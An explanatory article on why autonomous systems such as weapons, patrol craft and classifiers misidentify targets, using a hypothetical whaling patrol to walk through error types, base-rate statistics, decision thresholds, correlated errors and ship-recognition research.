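# Misidentification of targets by autonomous systems: causes, harm to bystanders and safeguards

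## What it means for a machine to misidentify a target

Some machines find and act on targets with little or no human choice in each case. Missiles and armed drones are the familiar examples, but traps that recognise pests, scanners that pick out people carrying weapons, driverless cars and software agents rely on the same kind of identification. A target is the object, person or computer system that someone has set such a machine to act on. The machine misidentifies a target when it treats something as one that is outside the intended category or is not the intended individual. A bystander is a person other than the intended target whom the action harms or endangers.

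Suppose an organisation sends out an uncrewed patrol craft to stop whaling ships. The craft carries radar, cameras and a launcher that shoots a line into a ship's propeller. One night it mistakes a freighter carrying sixty passengers for a whaler and fouls the freighter's propeller, leaving the ship to drift without power in a rising sea. No real instance of this particular mistake has come to light, though automated weapons have hit aircraft and merchant ships that nobody meant them to hit.

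The system can begin to misidentify the freighter at any of five steps. The first is detection, in which the radar has to separate a ship's echo from the clutter of the waves and follow it from sweep to sweep. If two ships pass close together, the software may swap their tracks and apply a correct identification of a whaler to the freighter.

The craft then classifies the object by comparing its sensor measurements with a target profile, the set of sensor features that it treats as the mark of a target. For weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a kind of military vehicle, which a profile might describe by its outline, how it appears to an infrared or radar sensor, and how fast and which way it is moving. A profile for whaling ships might include a hull length, a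 low speed and a stern ramp for hauling up carcasses. A freighter that loads vehicles over the stern also has a ramp, so it could match part of this profile.

Identifying the individual ship is a separate step. The craft may pick up the Automatic Identification System (AIS) signal, which a ship sends by radio to report its identity, position and course, and look up the number in a register. But the ship's crew can switch the signal off or enter false information. The craft then applies a rule to decide whether to act. For example, it might act if the match scores above 90 per cent and no other vessel lies within a mile, and otherwise ask a person ashore. The last step is the action, firing the line.

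Later steps in targeting do little to catch earlier mistakes. A strict decision rule does not protect a freighter that the classifier has scored as a whaler at 97 per cent, and a good launcher will hit the freighter as accurately as it would hit a whaler.

### Five kinds of error

According to the ICRC, the performance of an autonomous weapon (roughly, one that picks and attacks its own targets once someone has switched it on) depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately the sensors detect the relevant features, how reliably the software or fuse triggers the strike, and how accurately the strike lands. These four factors follow the parts of the weapon. A slightly different division, into five types of error, helps describe what happened to the freighter.

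The simplest misidentification is an error of category, as when the craft classifies a freighter as a whaler. The likelihood of this error depends largely on how the two categories differ. The ICRC compares two weapons. One responds to the sonar signature, shape and heading of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is less likely to set it off. The other is meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and it carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. In legal terms, the submarine is a military objective "by nature" and the truck only "by use". Whalers fall somewhere between. A large factory ship is fairly distinctive, but a small catcher may be a converted fishing boat, which only its crew's activity makes a whaler. People are harder still to classify. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may produce much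 the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it, though the law protects only the one who is surrendering.

Mistaking one individual target for another is different from mistaking a target's type. If an autonomous craft is ordered to disable one named whaler, it might disable a freighter instead because both ships came from the same yard with the same hull, or because its software garbled one digit of an Automatic Identification System (AIS) number. The ability to tell whalers from freighters in general is not much help here, because the craft has to identify a particular ship.

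A machine can also identify a target correctly but act on an outdated record. The freighter was a whaler until two years ago, when new owners converted her to carry cargo and passengers, but the register still lists her as a whaler. The craft identifies her correctly, down to the hull number, and acts on the old listing. Facts like this often change in war. On the ICRC's reading, a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way, and a person's status can change within seconds.

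An autonomous craft can hit the wrong ship even when it has identified its target correctly. For example, it might correctly identify a whaler and fire a line at it, but the wind could carry the line into a freighter passing behind.

The remaining possibility is a badly chosen target profile. The craft's programmer defined a whaler as any vessel over 80 metres long that moves through the whaling grounds at less than ten knots with its AIS off. A freighter with engine trouble and a dead transmitter meets every condition, so the craft targets it and leaves sixty passengers adrift, even though the sensors and software work as designed.

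Only the wrong category, the wrong individual and the outdated record are misidentification in the strict sense. When the line misses, the craft has still targeted the right ship. When the profile is bad, the craft correctly finds ships that match it, and the fault lies in the owners' instruction. The distinction between a bad profile and misidentification is not sharp, because one could argue that the owners intended to target whalers and that a freighter is not a whaler even if it fits their profile. The distinction is still worth keeping because the repairs differ. A better camera might fix an error of category, but with a bad profile it would only make the craft stop the wrong ships more reliably.

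Reports of accidents often don't distinguish between these five failures, and official terms such as the US Department of Defense's "unintended engagements" make it easy to confuse them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the causes that the department listed in 2012 for the failures behind such engagements, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A headline that a drone "hit the wrong target" could refer to any of these, so readers can't tell whether the machine mistook the object, had an old target list or missed.

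### False positives, false negatives and who pays for them

A false positive is a non-target that the machine labels as a target, and a false negative is a real target that it misses. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe the military version of a false positive, in which the system identifies a civilian as a combatant and will attack unless something stops it. For the patrol craft, the disabled freighter is a false positive and a whaler that it fails to identify is a false negative.

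The two errors harm different people. If the craft misses a whaler, its owners have failed in their aim and some whales die. If it disables the freighter, it harms passengers who had no say in its design and probably did not know it existed. The owners also choose how sure the craft must be before it acts. A higher threshold spares more freighters but lets more whalers through. The owners feel the effects of a missed whaler directly, but those of a disabled freighter only if somebody holds them to account. That gives them a reason to set the threshold too low, especially since most ships at sea are not whalers and even a fairly accurate craft may stop more freighters than whalers.

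The division is less clear when an air-defence system fails to identify an incoming missile, because the false negative may kill the people the system was there to protect, including civilians. A low threshold is easier to justify in that case than in the whaling case, though it puts anyone flying a harmless aircraft nearby at risk.

### Why a correct identification is not enough

Even if the ship really is a whaler, the craft should not necessarily disable it. The ship has a crew, a storm may be coming, and the organisation may have no right to stop anyone on the high seas, but a target profile includes none of this.

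Under the law of armed conflict, correctly identifying a target does not by itself make an attack lawful. The attacker must verify that the target is a military objective, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A machine could correctly recognise an enemy radar vehicle and still strike it next to a full bus, or correctly recognise an enemy soldier but strike him while he is unconscious and protected by law. The ICRC sees a particular difficulty with autonomous weapons because the user has to weigh harm against advantage before switching the weapon on, when nobody knows where or when it will strike or who will be nearby. The user must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period of its operation, would pass this test. The ICRC thinks that is possible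 only under strict limits on where, for how long and against what the weapon operates.

A low rate of misidentification is less reassuring than it sounds, because it excludes people harmed in attacks on correctly identified targets.

### Remote control, decision support and autonomous weapons

How a misidentification leads to harm depends on who makes the choice. If the patrol craft is remotely operated, a pilot ashore watches the video, decides that the ship is a whaler and fires the line. Software may steer the craft or draw boxes around ships on the screen, but a remotely piloted drone remains under human control even with such help, according to an overview of these weapons in Outlook India. The pilot, rather than the machine, makes the choice and can make every error described above.

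A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide. In this version the craft sends a duty officer a list of suspected whalers, with the freighter at the top. Blanchard and Bruun call the resulting risk indirect, since harm follows only if a person both believes the false label and acts on it. An autonomous weapon attacks without that human decision. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, can in practice make the officer a passive approver. Armed forces can use decision-support systems to draw up target lists well before an attack and to assess the damage after it, while autonomous weapons work only during the attack.

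An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC, information from sensors triggers the force, on the basis of a generalised target profile. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC adviser Neil Davison says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. A later ICRC statement (2026) concludes that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike. In this version of the whaling case, the freighter triggers the attack on itself by sailing past with an outline that fits the target profile, without any human having looked at the ship.

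A weapon can meet that definition without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, and it also includes close-in guns that shoot down missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target already defined. It reports that, apart from mines, armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, usually in places without civilians and with a supervisor who can intervene. The range of targets and settings is growing.

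The American definition is nearly the same. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, describes a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the passage, which expressly includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. (The 2012 version had "a human operator".) The definitions differ on marginal cases. The directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to mines, autonomous cyberspace capabilities or unarmed platforms, but does cover non-lethal force. A navy patrol craft with a line launcher would therefore probably come under it, but the same craft operated by a conservation group would not, because the directive binds only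 the department.

These definitions may change, because a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That seems too strong, since the Red Cross and the Pentagon agree on the core idea, but it is fair about particular systems. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. Whether the same hardware counts as an autonomous weapon therefore depends on its setting and on that day's orders.

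### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence on misidentification is uneven. Probability theory shows what to expect from a classifier of a given accuracy. Laboratory tests show how recognition models fail, and experiments show how well volunteers and professionals catch those failures. Civilian machines have undergone field trials, and public investigations have examined some of their accidents. Official inquiries have examined a few weapons disasters, most involving older systems. Evidence from current wars comes mainly from journalism, leaks, wreckage and statements by the warring parties.

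Armed forces rarely publish error rates, partly because of secrecy. States classify or only partly publicise many aspects of military AI systems, so researchers have to extrapolate, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of the technology. Unclassified documents can also be hard to obtain. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, weeks after it announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but did not release the text. The newest public version dates from 2018, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. Some figures presumably exist, since the U.S. Department of Defense requires its testers to assess the risk of failures and set standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service.

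Even an army willing to publish its misidentification rate would need to know how many objects its machines had examined and what each object they struck really was. It is often hard to establish what an object was after an explosion. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans took part in a given attack. Outsiders therefore cannot simply treat a count of civilians killed by drones as a count of machine errors.

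## How often an accurate classifier picks the wrong target

A classifier that is right about nearly every ship can still be wrong about most of the ships it labels as targets. Suppose the patrol craft examines 1,000 ships in a season, and 2 of them are whalers. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of whalers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other ships. On average it will flag 1.9 whalers and about 10 other ships, so only about 16 per cent of its flags are right. If the craft fires its line at every ship it flags, it will disable about five other ships for each whaler.

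The classifier's overall accuracy does not show how often it picks the wrong target. It labels 99 per cent of the ships correctly, but a craft with no sensors that labelled every ship harmless would score 99.8 per cent.

### Bayes' rule

The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the machine examines, here 0.2 per cent. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the machine's "target" labels that are correct, here 16 per cent. Bayes' rule connects the two. Call the base rate π, the share of targets that the machine flags s, and the share of non-targets that it flags q. Correct flags then make up πs of everything the machine examines, and false positives make up (1 − π)q, so

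PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds that a flag is right = π/(1 − π) × s/q

The first factor is the odds that a ship is a whaler before the classifier runs, which are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a target than a non-target. Here it is 95 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 95. Multiplying the two gives odds of 95 to 499, which is again a probability of 16 per cent.

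Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses this form to study software that predicts which defendants will commit violence if released before trial. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time and 891 to be right nine times in ten. Pollanen estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, from data on 4,743 people in a Florida county. Of these people, 17 per cent later committed a violent offence by the study's broad measure, so the tool's flags for violence were right 47 per cent of the time. At a base rate of 3 per cent, which is more typical of violent re-arrest before trial, they would be right about 12 per cent of the time.

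People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

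War can produce base rates as low as these. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot air-defence missile after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, and fired at friendly aircraft in two incidents. That is one error in about 20,000 flights, but two in eleven engagements. Both figures are rough, since many flights never came near a Patriot unit and others passed several. The Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. An officer who defended the system to Stars and Stripes, in *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, said that even if Patriot was to blame for two shoot-downs, about 99.8 per cent of sorties had escaped attack by their own side. He also counted more than 15,800 sorties, which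 would put the share nearer 99.99 per cent. That share may matter to a pilot about to take off, but it gives little idea of whether the object a Patriot is about to shoot at is really a missile.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change to the example | Whalers flagged | Other ships flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |
| The classifier catches every whaler | 2 | 10 | 17% |
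| It wrongly flags 0.1% of other ships, not 1% | 1.9 | 1 | 66% |
| The craft meets only 20 ships, 2 of them whalers | 1.9 | 0.2 | 91% |
| A second, independent check reviews each flag | 1.7 | 0.5 | 77% |

Catching more whalers hardly helps, because the false positives come from the other 998 ships. Axelsson found the same for software that detects computer intrusions. In his example, a site records a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from real intrusions. If the software detects all 20 and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless entries, two thirds of its alarms are real, but at one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2 per cent are.

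The largest improvement in the table needs no new equipment. The owners wait for a tip that both whalers are in a certain bay with 18 other ships, and send the craft only there. About 91 per cent of the same classifier's flags are then correct. A PPV measured in one place therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, even if the classifier performs equally well in both. The Red Cross gives legal reasons for limiting where autonomous weapons operate, but there is also a statistical reason, provided that the limits raise the share of real targets among the things a weapon encounters.

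### What a second check is worth

The second check in the table is a camera that looks at every ship the radar has flagged. It passes 90 per cent of whalers and wrongly passes 5 per cent of other ships, a likelihood ratio of 18. If its errors are independent of the radar's, the two ratios multiply to 1,710. Starting from odds of 1 to 499, that gives a 77 per cent chance that a ship passing both checks is a whaler.

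Independence is a strong assumption. It means that the camera is no more likely to err on a freighter that the radar wrongly flagged than on any other freighter. If both systems rely mainly on the stern ramp, the camera may confirm all ten of the ships that the radar wrongly flagged, removing none of the mistakes. If it repeats half of them, about 26 per cent of the remaining flags are right. The camera has to be tested on the radar's mistakes, because it could wrongly identify 5 per cent of all harmless ships as targets whether or not its errors are independent of the radar's.

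Engineers learned from ordinary software that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* examined the idea of having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. According to Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, they ran 27 versions through a million tests each. Many failed on the same tests, and the experimenters rejected the assumption that the versions fail independently at the 99 per cent confidence level.

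Language models also tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, as did models from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent while the best single model scored 91 per cent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98 per cent of the questions. Weak models in the vote may explain part of that gap. None of these models was identifying ships, and a radar and a camera may share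 fewer errors because they measure different things. But two image classifiers trained on similar photographs may make the same errors, as the language models did.

### When a flag is good enough to act on

Let p be the probability that a flagged ship is a whaler, H the harm of acting against a harmless ship, and B the benefit of acting against a whaler. Acting gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average only if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

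p > H / (H + B)

Doctors use this rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines B as the difference treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and H as the net harm it does to one who doesn't.

Any threshold implies a judgement about H and B, whether or not the person who set it intended one. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats patients at a 5 per cent risk implicitly judges a missed case to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. The patrol craft described earlier acted when its match score exceeded 90 per cent. If that score were a true probability, the craft's owners would be implicitly judging the harm of disabling a freighter to be only nine times the benefit of stopping a whaler.

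The score may not be a true probability. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and engineers can often improve it by rescaling the scores. However, Pollanen proves that rescaling leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged if it keeps the ships in the same order. The craft's scores would better match how often it is right, but it would be no better at telling whalers from freighters.

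Now suppose that leaving sixty passengers adrift is 1,000 times as bad as stopping a whaler is good, so H = 1,000B. The craft should act only if the probability that its target is a whaler exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. The odds must rise from 499 to 1 against to 1,000 to 1 in favour, so the evidence must favour "whaler" by about 499,000 to 1. The first classifier provides 95 to 1, and adding the independent camera raises this to 1,710 to 1. The first classifier and three independent checks as good as the camera would, in theory, narrowly exceed the requirement at 554,040 to 1, but together they would let about 31 per cent of the whalers go.

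It would also be very hard to show that a machine had reached this standard. To meet it, a single detector that caught 95 per cent of whalers could wrongly flag no more than one harmless ship in about 525,000. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to show it about 1.6 million harmless ships like those it meets in use, without one false positive. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA about software on which lives depend, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They add that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at such low rates either, so multiplying the ratios of several checks doesn't solve the problem.

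This depends less on the figure of 1,000 than one might expect. Someone who cares a great deal about whales could set H equal to B, and the evidence would still have to reach 499 to 1. Acting on the first classifier's flag alone is worthwhile only if disabling a freighter does less than a fifth as much harm as stopping a whaler does good. In air defence, the benefit of shooting down a real missile might be ten times the harm of shooting at a false one. The threshold would then fall to 9 per cent, so a flag that is right 16 per cent of the time would be enough to act on.

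The rule does not specify whose H and B should count. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* points out that Bayesian decision theory requires the user to supply the losses, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the threshold shifts with the decision-maker's values. This is less troubling in medicine, where the patient receives both the benefit and the harm and can have a say in the choice. The whaler's pursuers choose the threshold without asking the passengers. One could also argue that no benefit to the pursuers can make up for harm to a bystander, in which case passing the threshold would not be enough to justify acting.

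Besides firing or leaving the ship alone, the craft could gather more information by sailing closer, calling the ship by radio or asking a person ashore. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds between which a doctor should likewise order another test before deciding. The craft could also abstain, which means refusing to act while it is too uncertain. At 16 per cent, with a ship that will still be there in ten minutes, looking again is plainly better than firing.

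### How errors add up

If each action has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake and the actions are independent, the chance that 100 of them are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore about 63 per cent. In general it is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ for n actions with an error chance of e. A craft that always acted at the 99.9 per cent threshold would reach the same 63 per cent after about 1,000 actions. So a rule that is reasonable for each ship still makes it likely that a large fleet will eventually disable a freighter.

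The same calculation applies to everything a machine examines. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of matching a suspicious pattern by accident, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person has almost no chance of matching 15 facts chosen in advance, but about a 0.02 per cent chance of matching any 15 or more of the 1,000. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226. A target profile that accepts any sufficiently long list of partial matches has the same weakness.

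Errors with a common cause, unlike independent ones, tend to occur together. Suppose 100 craft run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes every one of them disable a freighter on its next action. The expected number of mistakes is still one, but the chance of any mistake is only 1 per cent. If the fault does occur, 100 freighters are adrift at once, which might overwhelm rescue services that could cope with one. With the error rate per case held fixed, this kind of dependence normally lowers the chance of at least one false alert, contrary to Pollanen's argument that it raises that chance.

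### Weak points of the model

The craft's owners have to guess the base rate. Axelsson admitted that the probabilities behind his calculation were subjective. If there is 1 whaler among the 1,000 ships, about 9 per cent of the flags are right, and if there are 4, about 28 per cent are. Most flags are therefore false even if the guess is wrong by a factor of two. A tenfold error can change that conclusion, since 66 per cent of the flags are right if there are 20 whalers. The guess is difficult to check, as the owners may learn what a ship was only if they stop it. Courts have the reverse problem, Pollanen notes, because they can observe new offences only among the defendants they release.

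The 1 per cent false positive rate is also an average, and the rate may be much higher for harmless ships that resemble the target. Suppose 50 of the 998 harmless ships have stern ramps like the target's and account for all ten false positives. Each of those 50 then has a 20 per cent chance of being flagged, and the rest have none. Pollanen's 2026 paper describes a similar case in which two groups of people offend equally often, but the police watch one more closely, so its members have longer records and look more like offenders. With assumed figures, flags are right 64 per cent of the time in the less-policed group and 11 per cent in the other.

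Opponents can increase that resemblance. CNA (2018), a non-profit research organisation that works for the US military, describes how some Iraqi forces in 2003 fought without uniforms and misused protected symbols such as the Red Crescent. Whalers who learned what the craft looked for could cover their ramps and copy a freighter's radio signal. If the craft then caught only 50 per cent of whalers, only 9 per cent of its flags would be right. The owners might respond by loosening the target profile until the craft caught 95 per cent again. But if the looser profile wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other ships, fewer than 4 per cent of flags would be right. Bayes' rule would still apply, but the error rates that testers measured before the whalers adapted would no longer be accurate.

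### The comparison with people

People make these mistakes too. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003. A machine whose flags are mostly wrong might still do better than the person it replaces. If a human lookout caught 90 per cent of whalers and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of other ships, 8 per cent of the lookout's flags would be right, half the machine's share.

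CNA's percentages cannot show whether this happens in war, because they are shares of casualties. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of times soldiers identified someone correctly, including the times they held their fire. CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit unintended people or objects. The comparison should use the same task, surroundings and base rate. It should also count total harm, because fifty craft with the lookout's error rate would examine far more ships than one lookout and disable far more freighters.

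Even a good sensor does not remove the need for such a comparison. CNA cites a study of Afghanistan in which drone strikes, despite high-resolution cameras and precise weapons, caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. People controlled those drones, and CNA traces the difference to how the forces passed on information and organised command. In the whaling example, doing better than the lookout would not be enough to justify firing the line, because both the machine and the lookout fall far short of 99.9 per cent and the owners can still leave the ship alone.

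## Laboratory tests of why recognition models err

In the whaling example, the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ships. Testers measure this rate by running a model on images that people have already labelled and counting its mistakes. The rate can differ greatly with different ships, sensors or waters, and experiments have found several reasons why.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers train the network on labelled pictures, adjusting its internal values until its labels mostly match theirs. The network can learn to identify whalers, for example, by anything in the training pictures that happens to separate them from other ships, because the engineers don't specify which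 features it should use.

The final layer produces one score for each class on a fixed list. Suppose the patrol craft's list is cargo ship, fishing vessel and whaler. A formula called softmax turns the scores a₁, a₂ and a₃ into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The share for class k is

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + exp(a₃))

Scores of 2, 1 and 4 give about 11 per cent for cargo ship, 4 per cent for fishing vessel and 84 per cent for whaler.

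Then an iceberg appears. It resembles nothing on the list, so all three scores fall by 5, to −3, −4 and −1. The softmax still gives 84 per cent for whaler, because only the differences between the scores affect the result. The list has no entry for "none of these", so the iceberg gets the label of the class with the highest score. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes this as the traditional design, in which the system must put every item into one of the classes it was trained on. Adding an "other" class helps only partly, because engineers would have to train it on examples and could not collect examples of every kind of object found at sea.

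### Telling fishing vessels from other ships

Research on ship recognition has concentrated on fishing vessels rather than whalers, largely because of illegal fishing. From August to November 2021, the US Defense Innovation Unit and the monitoring group Global Fishing Watch ran xView3, a competition to find ships in satellite radar images, which show ships at night and through cloud. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset, which has 991 images and 243,018 labelled objects. The organisers scored entries by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The winner scored 0.94 for telling vessels from fixed structures such as wind turbines and 0.84 for telling fishing vessels from other vessels. A model would score 0.84 if, for example, it found 84 per cent of the fishing vessels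 and 84 per cent of its "fishing" labels were right.

Human analysts often cannot tell a fishing vessel from another ship in these images, so the organisers took the fishing labels from AIS reports and from software that analyses AIS tracks. They could therefore score this task only on ships that broadcast AIS, even though the competition was meant to help find ships that do not.

Global Fishing Watch later built a classifier that labels ships as fishing or non-fishing without using their appearance. The classifier, described in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024), uses the ship's estimated length and eleven maps of the surrounding 100 kilometres, with features such as water depth, distance from port and the usual traffic. It labelled 90.5 per cent of 14,100 test cases correctly, compared with the 53 per cent it would have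 scored by always answering "non-fishing".

Models do worse when they also have to tell kinds of merchant ship apart. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) took six networks that other teams had trained on large collections of satellite images, left them unchanged, and trained a small classifier on top of each to label ships as cargo, tanker or fishing. They used two collections of radar images, FUSAR-Ship, which shows details down to about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip, which shows them down to about 20 metres. On the sharper images, the best model recognised 86 per cent of cargo ships, 82 per cent of tankers and 53 per cent of fishing vessels. On the coarser images, the figures were 93, 29 and 37 per cent. Retraining the whole network might have improved these results.

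A low recognition rate for fishing vessels mostly means false negatives. The rate for cargo ships is more worrying in the freighter's case, since 7 to 14 per cent of them were misclassified. Some of those were presumably labelled tankers, which would do no harm in the whaling case, but the error rate is still far above 1 per cent.

Models can also use a ship's movements to identify it. Nielsen (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks*, divided eight days of Danish AIS data from the waters around Bornholm in the Baltic into 1,910 trips, and described each by 31 features such as speed, course and hull size. The best model classified 92 per cent of 382 test trips correctly. Most of its 30 or so mistakes were between cargo ships and tankers, which cross the strait in much the same way. The test set had only 12 fishing trips, so a single error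 would shift the result for fishing vessels by eight percentage points. Nielsen also left out rare types such as military and police ships, and would probably have left out a whaler too.

### Ships that send no signal, or a false one

A ship's absence from public AIS data is only weak evidence that it is a whaler. According to Paolo and colleagues, 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels do not appear in these data, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of other vessels. Absence is therefore about three times as common among fishing vessels, a likelihood ratio of about 3. If whalers behaved like fishing vessels, absence would shorten the odds against a ship being a whaler from 499 to 1 to about 170 to 1.

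A ship can also be silent without its crew having anything to hide. Many ships are not required to carry AIS, and many of the cargo ships and tankers missing from the data were in areas where satellites receive the signals poorly. Silence is also more common in some places than in others. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, estimated that silent ships accounted for about 35 per cent of longline fishing activity north of Madagascar but 10 per cent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

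A classifier that relies on AIS takes in any false data a ship sends. The most influential feature in one of Nielsen's best models was the antenna's position along the hull, which comes from dimensions in the ship's own AIS messages. The answers he scored the models against also came from AIS, so if a crew had consistently declared a fishing vessel to be a cargo ship, the model would have been scored as correct for classifying it as one. Innocent errors are also common. Nielsen found a police vessel that had been moored for two days while reporting that it was under way, and positions so inaccurate that he suspected GPS jamming.

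Global Fishing Watch checks a ship's declared length against its length in radar images, but the estimate from the image is typically off by about 22 metres. The check would expose a 40-metre boat declared as a 150-metre freighter, but not a 90-metre whaler declared as a 100-metre freighter.

### New sensors and new waters

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Awais and colleagues produced one by training each classifier on one of their two radar collections and testing it on the other. The model that had been best at recognising fishing vessels recognised none of them, whichever collection it was trained on.

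Overall accuracy did not reflect this failure. Another model, Prithvi, trained on the coarse images and tested on the sharp ones, still labelled 64.5 per cent of ships correctly, because it labelled nearly every ship as cargo and that was the share of cargo ships in the test. It recognised no tankers and under 1 per cent of the fishing vessels.

Two models trained on the sharp images still found about 60 per cent of the fishing vessels in the coarse ones, though results varied widely between runs, and they missed almost all the tankers. The experiment can't isolate the cause of the collapse, because the satellites, the processing and the mix of ships all differed. Resolution alone differed greatly. A 60-metre trawler is about 40 resolvable points long in the sharp images and three in the coarse ones.

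Models that use ordinary camera images have the same problem. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) reports on a ship detector that other researchers had adapted to their own photographs. The adaptation raised its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding objects and drawing boxes around them, from 0.33 to 0.95. On 1,000 images from a new site it scored only 0.46, apparently because most of what it had learned from the adaptation applied only to the original photographs. A general-purpose detector with no special training on ships scored about the same.

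### Backgrounds and other incidental cues

In the best-known story about incidental cues, which probably never happened, an army trains a neural network to find tanks among trees. The network passes every test but fails in the field, because the photographers had taken all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions differ in the weather, the country and the decade, and none leads back to a report of the experiment. In the 1960s, researchers did train programs on aerial photographs of tanks. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk from that time whether the lighting might explain the results, and the story may have begun when people retold his question as a finding.

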